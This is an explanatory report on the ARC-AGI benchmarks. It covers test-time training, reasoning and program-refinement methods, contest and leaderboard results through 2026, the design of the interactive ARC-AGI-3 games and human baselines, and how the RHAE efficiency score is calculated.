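A neural network can learn from many past puzzles to output an answer grid directly, without ever stating a rule. Normally its weights stay fixed once training ends. In test-time training, the network takes a few more training steps on the examples of the very puzzle it has to solve. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, describe how this helped them win an earlier ARC contest, the 2023 ARCathon. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested the parts of a similar procedure one by one. Applied to the largest-shape puzzle, it goes like this:

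1. Hide the output of one example and treat that example as a test. The puzzle has two examples, so this gives two practice tasks: predict the yellow block from the red example, and predict the red bar from the yellow one.
2. Make more practice tasks by rotating, flipping or recolouring all the grids of a task in the same way. In one version the red bar stands upright, and in another it is purple. Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 practice tasks per puzzle.
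3. Train on these tasks. To save computation, the original weights stay as they are, and training changes only a small set of additional weights (a LoRA adapter), which starts afresh for each puzzle.
4. Transform the test input in several ways and have the network answer each version. When the grid is turned by 90 degrees, for example, the green bar lies flat and the answer should be a row of five green cells.
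5. Undo each transformation, so that the row of five becomes a column again, and let the answers vote. The two grids with the most votes become the two attempts.

Hiding outputs makes the practice useful. The red example alone is consistent with keeping the red shape, the topmost shape or the largest shape. If the network keeps the topmost shape, it predicts the hidden yellow block incorrectly, and the training step shifts its weights towards rules that predict both outputs.

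On 80 puzzles, test-time training increased the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter network about sixfold. The network solved 55% fewer puzzles without the rotated and recoloured copies, 38% fewer when it practised on single input-output pairs with no other example for context, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter. Cole and Osman report gains of a similar size on the private ARC-AGI-1 set, where transforming and voting multiplied accuracy by 2.6 and adding test-time training tripled that.

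The copies help so much because people built them using the knowledge that a typical ARC rule still holds after a rotation or a change of colours. In Chollet's ratio, this would count as prior knowledge, even though the weight updates are real learning from the puzzle's own examples. Akyürek and colleagues had also trained the network on synthetic puzzles beforehand, so it did not start from nothing.

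Test-time training raised the score of a larger network, with eight billion parameters, from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public evaluation set. Another team's network reached 53.0% with the same procedure, and adding that team's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, about the same as an average person's 60.2%. However, the combined system of Akyürek and colleagues scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set. Part of the drop is expected because the public puzzles are easier, but those puzzles may also have been in the original training data of the underlying Llama 3 models.

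The method also works outside ARC, but with smaller gains. It raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% on 27 kinds of language problem from the collection BIG-Bench Hard, which can't be rotated or recoloured as ARC grids can. It helped most with tasks that follow a regular pattern, such as closing brackets in the right order. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which requires working through several steps.

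### Test-time training in the contests

Test-time training dominated the 2024 contest, which still used ARC-AGI-1. The winning team, the ARChitects, trained a language model to write grids as text and trained it again on each hidden puzzle. The system collected the answers to which the model assigned a reasonably high probability, then ranked them by how probable they remained when the puzzle was rotated or flipped, rather than using a simple vote. It scored 53.5% on the private set. Cole and Osman's team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but did not release its code, so it could not win a prize.

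The 2024 contest methods scored only in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles released in 2025, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025). The winner of the 2025 contest, NVARC, still used the ARChitects' basic design. Its two members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model on 3.26 million samples, made from synthetic puzzles and three existing ARC-style collections, and trained a separate adapter on each hidden puzzle. Combined with components based on tiny recursive networks, this system scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new kind of model, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%.

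Sorokin and Puget relied heavily on synthetic data, but adding more does not always help. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* continued training the released NVARC model in several ways. Training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better use of the graphics cards raised it to 33.06%. None of the versions that added the paper's own synthetic puzzles to this training scored higher than the version without them. The scores of identical runs typically differed by about two percentage points, so the gain from the real puzzles is modest but probably not due to chance.

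### Long chains of reasoning

General-purpose language models did badly on ARC for years. By ARC Prize's figures, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although models had become much larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a "step-function increase" in ability.

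A model that answers immediately has to produce the first cell of the output without writing out any reasoning. On the largest-shape puzzle, it must arrive at a rule in a single pass through its network. A reasoning model can first write "keep the topmost shape", check this against the yellow example, find that the topmost shape there is a single red cell, and try another rule. Chollet and colleagues found such corrections in the published reasoning of several models. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrote "I need to re-examine the box configuration" after an idea failed.

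In ARC Prize's tests, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. It used an average of about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases, so the improvement came from making more attempts and choosing among them rather than from thinking longer within each attempt.

Researchers disagreed about what happened during each attempt at a puzzle. Chollet described an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. In his account, the model responds to a prompt by fetching one program and applying it, so it fails if the task needs a program that is not in the store. He suggested that o3 builds new programs by searching through possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which are promising, much as the game-playing system AlphaZero searches through possible moves. He said that this explanation of o3 was speculation.

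Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes a simpler description from OpenAI's Nat McAleese. He wrote that o3's predecessor, o1, was "just an LLM trained with RL", and that o3 took this further. Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens behaviour that led to a reward, such as a chain of thought that ended in a correct answer. On this account, o3 writes a single chain of thought from beginning to end, and any ideas it tries and rejects are part of that text. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also thought o1 and o3 could work this way.

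Practice on similar puzzles may also explain part of the result. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on the same semi-private set, but OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model, so the lower score does not show how much the ARC training contributed.

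Newer models that anyone can download allow a better comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at the highest. Both tests used the same trained model, so practice alone cannot explain the difference, though practice may still be what makes the long reasoning effective. Qwen3.8-27B generates its reasoning as one continuous chain, without a separate search program, and far exceeds the 3% that the released o3 scored on ARC-AGI-2. A model can therefore do well on these puzzles without the kind of search that Chollet described. This makes McAleese's account of o3 more plausible, though OpenAI has never published the details.

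### Programs that a model writes and revises

As Chollet pointed out in his comments on o3, a computer cannot execute a chain of thought written in ordinary language, so only another model can judge whether it is right. If a model writes its rule as a program instead, a computer can run the program on the examples and compare the results with the correct outputs.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced all the examples. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method scored 42% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o scored 9% on the same puzzles when it answered directly, so most of Greenblatt's score came from generating many programs and checking them.

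In a refinement loop, a system revises its earlier attempts. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman describes an evolutionary version. For each puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes 200 Python functions, and a computer scores each of them on the examples. On the largest-shape puzzle, a function that keeps the red shape would get the first example right but return a single red cell for the second. The most successful functions become the starting point for a new generation, and the best two at the end produce the two answers. In 2025, Berman switched from Python to rules in plain language, which can express ideas that are awkward to program. However, a language model has to carry out these rules and may make mistakes.

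The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% in late 2025, at a much higher cost per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5. The model's weights did not change, so the entire gain came from how the loop used the model. Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to build such loops into their own products eventually. They also noted that a loop helps only if the model already knows enough about the kind of task.

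*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how many more of the 120 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are solved when a language model's programs are revised. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the programs, and an evolutionary search then changed and recombined pieces of them without calling the model again. The search raised the average number of solved puzzles from 41.8 to 51.7 when it started with one program per puzzle, and from 49.2 to 58.4 when it started with two. It usually took only a few seconds per puzzle, but it solved none when it started without programs from a language model.

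Consulting the model during the search was less useful. With the same number of calls, it did not clearly beat asking for more programs and keeping the best. Much of the success of repeatedly generating and revising programs may therefore come from having many candidates and a reliable check, at least with this model and these puzzles.

A system can also use a check on the examples to decide when to stop. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ended the search once they had two programs that fitted all the examples but gave different answers to the test. This saved nearly half of the 16 calls they allowed per puzzle. Stopping at the first program that fitted would have saved more calls but solved about ten fewer puzzles, because the first such program is often wrong.

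### When to write a program and when to answer directly

A program that fits every example can still express the wrong rule. On the largest-shape puzzle, the rule "ignore anything blue or green, then keep the largest shape that remains" gives the right output for both examples. On the test input, it wrongly discards the green bar and returns the red block. Running the program on the examples cannot expose the mistake, because the green and blue shapes disappear in both.

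Li and colleagues compared writing a program (induction) with predicting the output grid directly (transduction). They trained the same eight-billion-parameter model for each approach on the same 100,000 synthetic puzzles. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, the induction model solved 18.8% of puzzles and the transduction model 15.3%, but each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. Retraining with different random starting points hardly changed which puzzles each approach could solve, so the small overlap was not due to chance.

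Programs did better on puzzles that require counting, exact calculation or a combination of several ideas, while direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. A person sees this at a glance, but a program needs a precise definition that also covers ragged or lopsided shapes. A simple way to combine the two methods is to use a program's answer if the program fits all the examples, and to predict the grid directly if no such program is found. With more data, more samples and test-time training for the direct predictor, this combination scored 56.75%, against 38% for programs alone and 43% for direct prediction alone.

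How well the two approaches complement each other depends on how good each one is. The direct predictor at first solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the program writer could solve, but it solved 73.5% after Akyürek and colleagues applied their version of test-time training to it. Direct prediction can therefore solve many of the puzzles that seemed to require a program.

Recent reasoning models can do worse when they write a program than when they answer directly with a grid. In the study by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when it answered directly and could reason first. It solved 68 in the best program-writing setup, where it had to use a library of 91 grid operations. Answering directly used more calls to the model, but even with a single call per test input, it did about as well as writing programs did with five to ten calls per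 puzzle. Only seven puzzles were solved with programs but not with direct answers.

The model found programs that fitted the examples for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but at least 38 of those puzzles remained unsolved because the submitted programs failed on the test. It also found a fitting program for 27 of the 28 puzzles that only direct answers solved. On the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, Li and colleagues had found that only about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong on the test. Their figure counts programs rather than puzzles, but the two results suggest that more wrong rules can fit a few examples when the correct rule is complex.

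This comparison has two limitations. Part of the handicap came from the library, since the model wrote better programs when it could use ordinary Python, but 21 of the puzzles it solved directly remained unsolved in every program-writing setup. The puzzles were also public, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. A memorised output grid would help much more with reproducing the grid than with writing a program to generate it.

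Programs can still serve as a check on direct answers. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Qwen3.8-27B first answers with a grid and then writes a program, which the system runs on the examples. If the program fits the examples, its output is a good candidate for the second attempt. This method, extra training and better use of the available time together raised the model's score from 26.8% to 44.0% under the contest's limits on computation. Most of the gain came from changes to how the model ran rather than from the training. A larger open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 56.7% under the same limits when it could test its programs with a tool.

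### Scores of general models since 2020

The best general models now do well on the grid puzzles without a refinement loop around them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 led ARC Prize's *Results* with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Earlier scores show that this change is recent.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
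| December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7% (87.5% with more computation) | – |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | 53% | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

In December 2024, ARC Prize expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version of o3 scored 3%. A year later, Chollet and colleagues judged that AI systems mainly needed better engineering, rather than new ideas, to reach the 85% accuracy required for the contest's grand prize. Claude Fable 5 passed 85% within six months but was ineligible for the prize, which is reserved for efficient open-source systems.

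ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. Between June and November 2026, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 98.5%, and no entry scored higher. In a puzzle with two test inputs, each input is worth half a point, so a score of 98.5% on 100 puzzles means losing 1.5 points. The models may all be failing on the same few inputs. If so, it would be worth checking whether those puzzles have a single reasonable answer.

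Smaller models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 still differ widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and 23.5%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which came out in October 2026, scored 22.7% and 1.9%. Its ARC-AGI-2 score is lower than o3's in 2025.

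## What do interactive environments test that fixed puzzles do not?

A fixed puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start. In the largest-shape puzzle, the second example already rules out "keep the topmost shape". In an interactive environment, the solver has to gather such evidence itself by acting, watching what changes, and choosing a next action whose result will distinguish one possible rule from another. It may also have to find out what counts as winning and plan a series of moves to get there.

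ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game, cd82, that makes all of these demands. One key rotates a container, another dips or pours paint, and the player wins by reproducing a picture in the top left corner. A fixed puzzle about the same rule could show several container positions, each beside the painting it produces. In the game, the player sees only a coloured grid and has to find out what the keys do, then guess that the picture in the corner is a target. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly says that fixed puzzles test whether a solver can apply an abstraction to a new input, while the games test whether it revises its beliefs as evidence arrives.

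### Earlier benchmarks made from games

Researchers have long tested learning programs on games, but most of the early tests left out part of this problem. Programs that mastered Atari video games or Go practised for millions or billions of steps in a game whose rules never changed. Procgen, a collection of games from 2020, automatically generates new levels, which makes memorising them useless. But the rules and objectives stay constant, so in Chollet's terms Procgen tests only local generalisation.

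General game playing contests, which began in 2005, varied the game so that nobody could tailor a program to one game. But the programs received each game's rules in a formal language, so they had to plan but not discover how the game worked. Later contests in general video game playing used simple arcade-style games written in a shared description language. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave people games of this kind without instructions, and most players learned them within minutes.

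In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that a test of adaptation needs newly invented games. They want to measure how quickly a player builds a world model, an internal account of an environment's objects, rules and causes. An unseen level of a familiar game is not enough, because the player can reuse an old world model or look up a walkthrough.

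They set three requirements. Each game must have a new structure, average people must find it intuitive, and the collection must be diverse. Some games should depend on physics and others on the intentions of other players, and some should come without instructions while others include a tutorial or a character who demonstrates a move. The first two requirements are hard to meet together, since people tend to find a game intuitive when it resembles something they know.

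Games also become less novel as players gain experience, so Ying and colleagues want a process that keeps producing new ones, for example by changing the rules of existing games, rather than a fixed set. Chollet is a co-author of the paper, as is Zenna Tavares, who helped build the AutumnBench benchmark. The paper uses both ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench as examples, so it is better read as an explanation of the ideas behind them than as an independent assessment.

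### Free exploration followed by a test

AutumnBench separates learning from testing. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) bases the benchmark on a two-phase protocol called WorldTest. In the first phase, the player explores an environment without a score or a goal and can reset it at any time. The player knows what type of test will follow, but not the specific question. In the second phase, the player pursues an explicit objective in a modified version of the environment.

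The benchmark has 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. In one of them, adding a grey block lowers a balloon. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129. In one test the player chooses the hidden part of a scene from six options, in another they have to notice when a rule changes, and in the third they have to reach a target arrangement. To notice that adding a block no longer lowers the balloon, a player needs to have understood the rule, not just memorised a winning sequence of moves.

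Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The human result was better than every model's in every environment and on every type of test. However, twenty people attempted each problem, and the human result is their 80th-percentile score. On a test marked only right or wrong, five correct answers out of twenty are enough for full marks. The models had only one attempt per problem, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between a model and a typical person.

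The records of exploration are more informative. People reset every environment at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. The overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Some models also identified contradictions between what they observed in the test and the rules they had learned, but still relied on those rules. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish that resets cause better learning. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

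### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

In ARC-AGI-3, every action counts towards the score from the first move, so the player has to learn the game while trying to win it.

The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. A game can use up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Each action produces a new grid, sometimes after a short animation. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do. The prompt for models states only that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win. The designers publish a four-character code for each game instead of its informal name, so players get no clues from the name.

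Each game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 in total. The first level is deliberately easy and shows the player how the controls work. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a horizontal mirror line that the player can move, and lets the player select pieces. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 320 rules that a player needs to complete the public games, or about 13 per game.

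The mirror game illustrates the four abilities that the designers set out to test:

- **Exploration.** The player presses keys to see what moves.
- **Modelling.** The player works out that pieces and reflections are linked, and uses this to predict the next move. The fixed puzzles already tested this ability.
- **Goal-setting.** The player guesses that the yellow cells are targets.
- **Planning and execution.** The player finds a sequence of moves that covers every target, and changes it if something unexpected happens.

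The term "goal-setting" overstates the third ability. *ARC-AGI-3* links it to autonomy and to an agent's "own intrinsic drive", but each game has one winning condition, which the designer chose in advance. The player has to infer that goal, which is harder than reading it in a prompt but does not involve deciding what is worth doing.

### Checks for novelty and luck

ARC Prize set up its own game studio to build the environments. Players need the same core knowledge as for the earlier puzzles, plus basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. Each game is meant to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark.

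The designers compare two of their games by asking whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. Suppose each game needs a 200-line program. The pair would fail if a joint program needed 200 lines or fewer. If the games shared half of their logic, the joint program would need about 300 lines, 25% less than the combined 400, and the pair would pass.

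The test is therefore lenient. A program that solves both games cannot be shorter than the shortest program that solves either one. If the separate programs were as short as possible, two games could fail the test only if their content were essentially identical. In practice, programs are somewhat longer than necessary, so the test can catch near-duplicates, but it does not guarantee that the games have little in common.

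Other checks test whether a player could win by luck. A program first plays at random for up to 50,000 steps to catch games that anyone could win by accident. It then plays for a million steps and must not complete any level after the first. The designers also map the positions a player can reach in a level and the actions that connect them. They use this map to estimate the probability that random play wins, and reject levels where that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

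The designers allow some luck in opening levels. In the first level of the public game ls20, random play wins once in 355 tries. Their limit on winning by chance applies only to blind guessing. A program that remembers which positions it has visited and systematically tries the rest can do much better than chance without understanding the game, and the leading entries in a 2025 preview contest worked roughly this way.

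### Public and hidden games

The benchmark has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Most of the games are therefore hidden, whereas the organisers published most of the puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones and draw on a wider range of rules, few of which appear in the public games.

The organisers made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones so that practice on games like the public ones would help less. The public games now only demonstrate the format, and the official leaderboard excludes scores on them.

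This makes the benchmark harder to prepare for, but also harder to check. Outsiders can't confirm that the hidden games differ from the public ones as described, and the organisers have released recordings of human play only for the public set. The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Han and colleagues use only public games, so their findings concern the easier part of the benchmark.

### What "humans score 100%" means

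When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it announced: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure comes from sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.) A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game completed. Participants had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game, although they could restart the level they were on. They received the same instructions as the models, and nobody told them that the games were part of an AI test.

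About ten people tried each game, and the organisers accepted it only if at least two of them independently completed every level. As with the similar claim about ARC-AGI-2, "humans score 100%" means only that every game passed this test. Most people might still fail a given game. The 100% figure was also guaranteed, because the organisers sent games that fell short back to their developers for revision.

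The recordings from the public games give a better idea of how a typical person does. In 145 of 342 attempts (42%), the player completed the whole game.

| Public game | Attempts | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 |

The rate is probably lower on the hidden games, which are harder. However, completing at least six levels in a row is much stronger evidence of understanding than solving a single grid puzzle, which someone might do by luck. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the pay may also have led some people to give up early on hard games. The organisers excluded participants who did this throughout a session, but the median unsuccessful attempt still lasted less than six minutes.

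For an AI, according to ARC Prize, a score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. This is much more demanding than having two people out of ten finish each game. The launch announcement therefore compared two different measures, and a typical person would not have scored 100% on the scale used for the models. The gap in March was still very large, since the best models could barely get past the opening levels.

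### What the replays reveal

ARC-AGI-3 records every action, and often the reasoning behind it, so researchers can study how a model fails as well as how often. In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 runs of the public games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The analysts wrote down how to win each game, then had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with these solutions. After checking the findings by hand, they identified three main patterns.

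In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth step how to rotate the container and apply paint, but it never inferred that it should turn the container to the right position and then dip it to match the picture in the corner.

In other runs, a model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout. The models also saw Tetris, Pong, Frogger and several other games in environments that only looked like them, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games.

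The third pattern was winning a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using the incorrect rule that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that this mistake did not matter. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the game's rules.

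The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but often failed to commit to any of them. In ar25, it recognised the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. This comparison is less reliable than the individual examples because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test. The analysts used a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself, which may have changed how it played.

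Some of these failures may have come from poor memory rather than poor reasoning. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI used a harness that retained the model's earlier reasoning. A model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning will have trouble turning observations into a rule or applying what it learned in one level to the next. The May replays cannot show whether this or a real inability to generalise caused the failures.

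By September 2026, replays showed GPT-6 Astra keeping track of a game's rules, current state and next steps together, whereas Opus 4.7 had isolated observations about cd82. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. In wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, its position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing.

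It is less clear how much the notation contributed to Astra's success. ARC Prize saw similar but less precise notes from other models, and did not test Astra without them. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the official Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its hidden reasoning, so the compact notes evidently left out much that the model needed. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

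### How people learn the same games

The replays alone do not show whether people make the same mistakes as the models. Liu and colleagues collected 144 successful runs from 64 participants who thought aloud while playing the public games, and compared them with 119 successful runs by language models in three advanced harnesses.

People also drew analogies to things outside the game, in 26% of their runs compared with 22% for the models. One participant took an object in bp35 for a teleporting pipe from Super Mario, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work. Using an analogy is therefore not a failure in itself. The problem in the May replays was that the models kept their analogies for too long. In the successful runs, people corrected 11 of the 15 false beliefs they had clearly accepted, and the models corrected 451 of 593, about three-quarters in both cases. The models' total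 may be higher partly because they write their beliefs down, while people leave many unspoken.

People were more often content with a rough idea of the rules than the models were. In half of their runs, people described some rule without its exact conditions or amounts, for instance that an enemy follows the player's path. The models did this in 14% of runs, and more often recorded precise coordinates and timings. People also seemed to explore without a particular theory more often, but this comparison is uncertain because many of the models' exploratory actions served several purposes at once.

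GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling in this study, and the researchers agreed with nearly all of the labels they checked by hand. The larger limitation is that the study compares only successful runs. It shows that people and models can reach the same result in somewhat different ways, but not what separates those who succeed from those who fail.

### Are grid games too narrow a sample?

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. This makes it more important to know what the games leave out. They are turn-based and deterministic, and each has a definite way to win. Unfamiliar situations outside games often have none of these features, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world.

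Liu and colleagues point to narrower gaps. In many of the games, an action has an immediate and visible effect close to where it happens, so a player can work out the rule from a few observations. Few rules depend on hidden states or take effect only after a delay. Players also need only fairly short plans. Once people had recognised the main rules of a level, they needed about 95 more actions on average to complete it, and the models needed about 49.

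*Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article from New York University, makes a constructive version of the objection, arguing for a "vast, evolving ecosystem" of games in place of isolated challenges. ARC-AGI-3 has made the article's title out of date, but the argument for variety still stands.

For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 of the most popular games on Apple's App Store and the PC platform Steam. People then tested the games and helped to correct them. Each game took about 30 minutes to produce. The collection includes action, puzzle and board games, and many run in real time.

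| | ARC-AGI-3 | AutumnBench | AI GameStore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the games | Newly invented | Newly written, including some Atari-like games and simulations of natural processes | Adapted from popular games |
| What the player knows at the start | The available actions | The available actions and the type of test | A description of the game and its controls |
| Timing | Turn-based | Real time for people, step by step for models | Real time, with pauses for models |

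When Ying and colleagues tested seven models in early 2026, the best reached 8.5% of the median human score. They averaged the scores with a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that equalled the median person on 60 games and got the minimum score on the other 40 would average only about 16%. Even so, the models did worse than people on most of the games, especially those that required memory, planning or learning how the game worked. They did about as badly on games that need little speed or coordination, so slow reactions were probably not the main cause.

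A few months later, Han and colleagues tested whether success on ARC-AGI-3 extends to other formats. Their harness, VISTA, shows a model images of the game and lets it look back at any earlier frame. With VISTA, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It also beat the human median on the 10 public games in AI GameStore and the novice players' results on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The skills models use on turn-based grids therefore extend to some other games.

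The games' appearance still affected scores. When Han and colleagues rendered the ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions without changing the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99 to 84. They also caution that the models were released after the public games, so the training data may have included those games.

AI GameStore has a different weakness as a test of adaptation, because its games are based on popular ones and come with a description. It covers many formats, but its rules are more familiar than those of ARC-AGI-3, which are new but all presented in a single format. A system that does well on both has not necessarily shown that it can learn new rules in a wide range of settings.

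## How is efficiency turned into a score?

An ARC-AGI-3 score combines how far a system gets in each game with how few actions it needs. ARC Prize calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions the system and people take on each level, so the score depends on what counts as an action and which people are used for the comparison.

An action is any turn in which the player sends a command to the game. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), and returns the player only to the start of that level. Thinking, running code and calling tools do not count as actions.

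The baseline for each level is the upper-median human's number of actions. ARC Prize ranks the action counts of first-time players who completed the level and takes the middle one, or the higher of the middle two if the number of players is even. *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example that third place sets the baseline whether four or five people finish. If four players needed 12, 15, 20 and 40 actions, the baseline would be 20.

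A level's baseline is based only on people who complete it. In the public game sp80, only two of twelve players completed the last level, so the slower of those two would set the baseline. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, who on hard levels does better than a typical person.

### From actions to a percentage

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions.
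2. Square the result, and reduce it to 1.15 if it is higher. A level that the system does not complete scores 0.
3. Average the level scores within a game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
4. If the average exceeds the weighted share of levels completed, reduce it to that share.
5. Average the scores of all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent completes the first four but fails the last.

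| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | 5.5 |

The game scores 5.5/15, or 36.7%, although the agent completed 80% of the levels. Without squaring, levels 2 and 4 would each score 0.5 and the game would score 46.7%. The limit in step 4 is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it doesn't affect this score.

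Later levels count more because the first ones are easy and a player may get through them by luck. Real games have more than five levels, which makes the difference larger. In lf52, which has ten levels, the first counts for less than 2% of the game's score and the last for about 18%.

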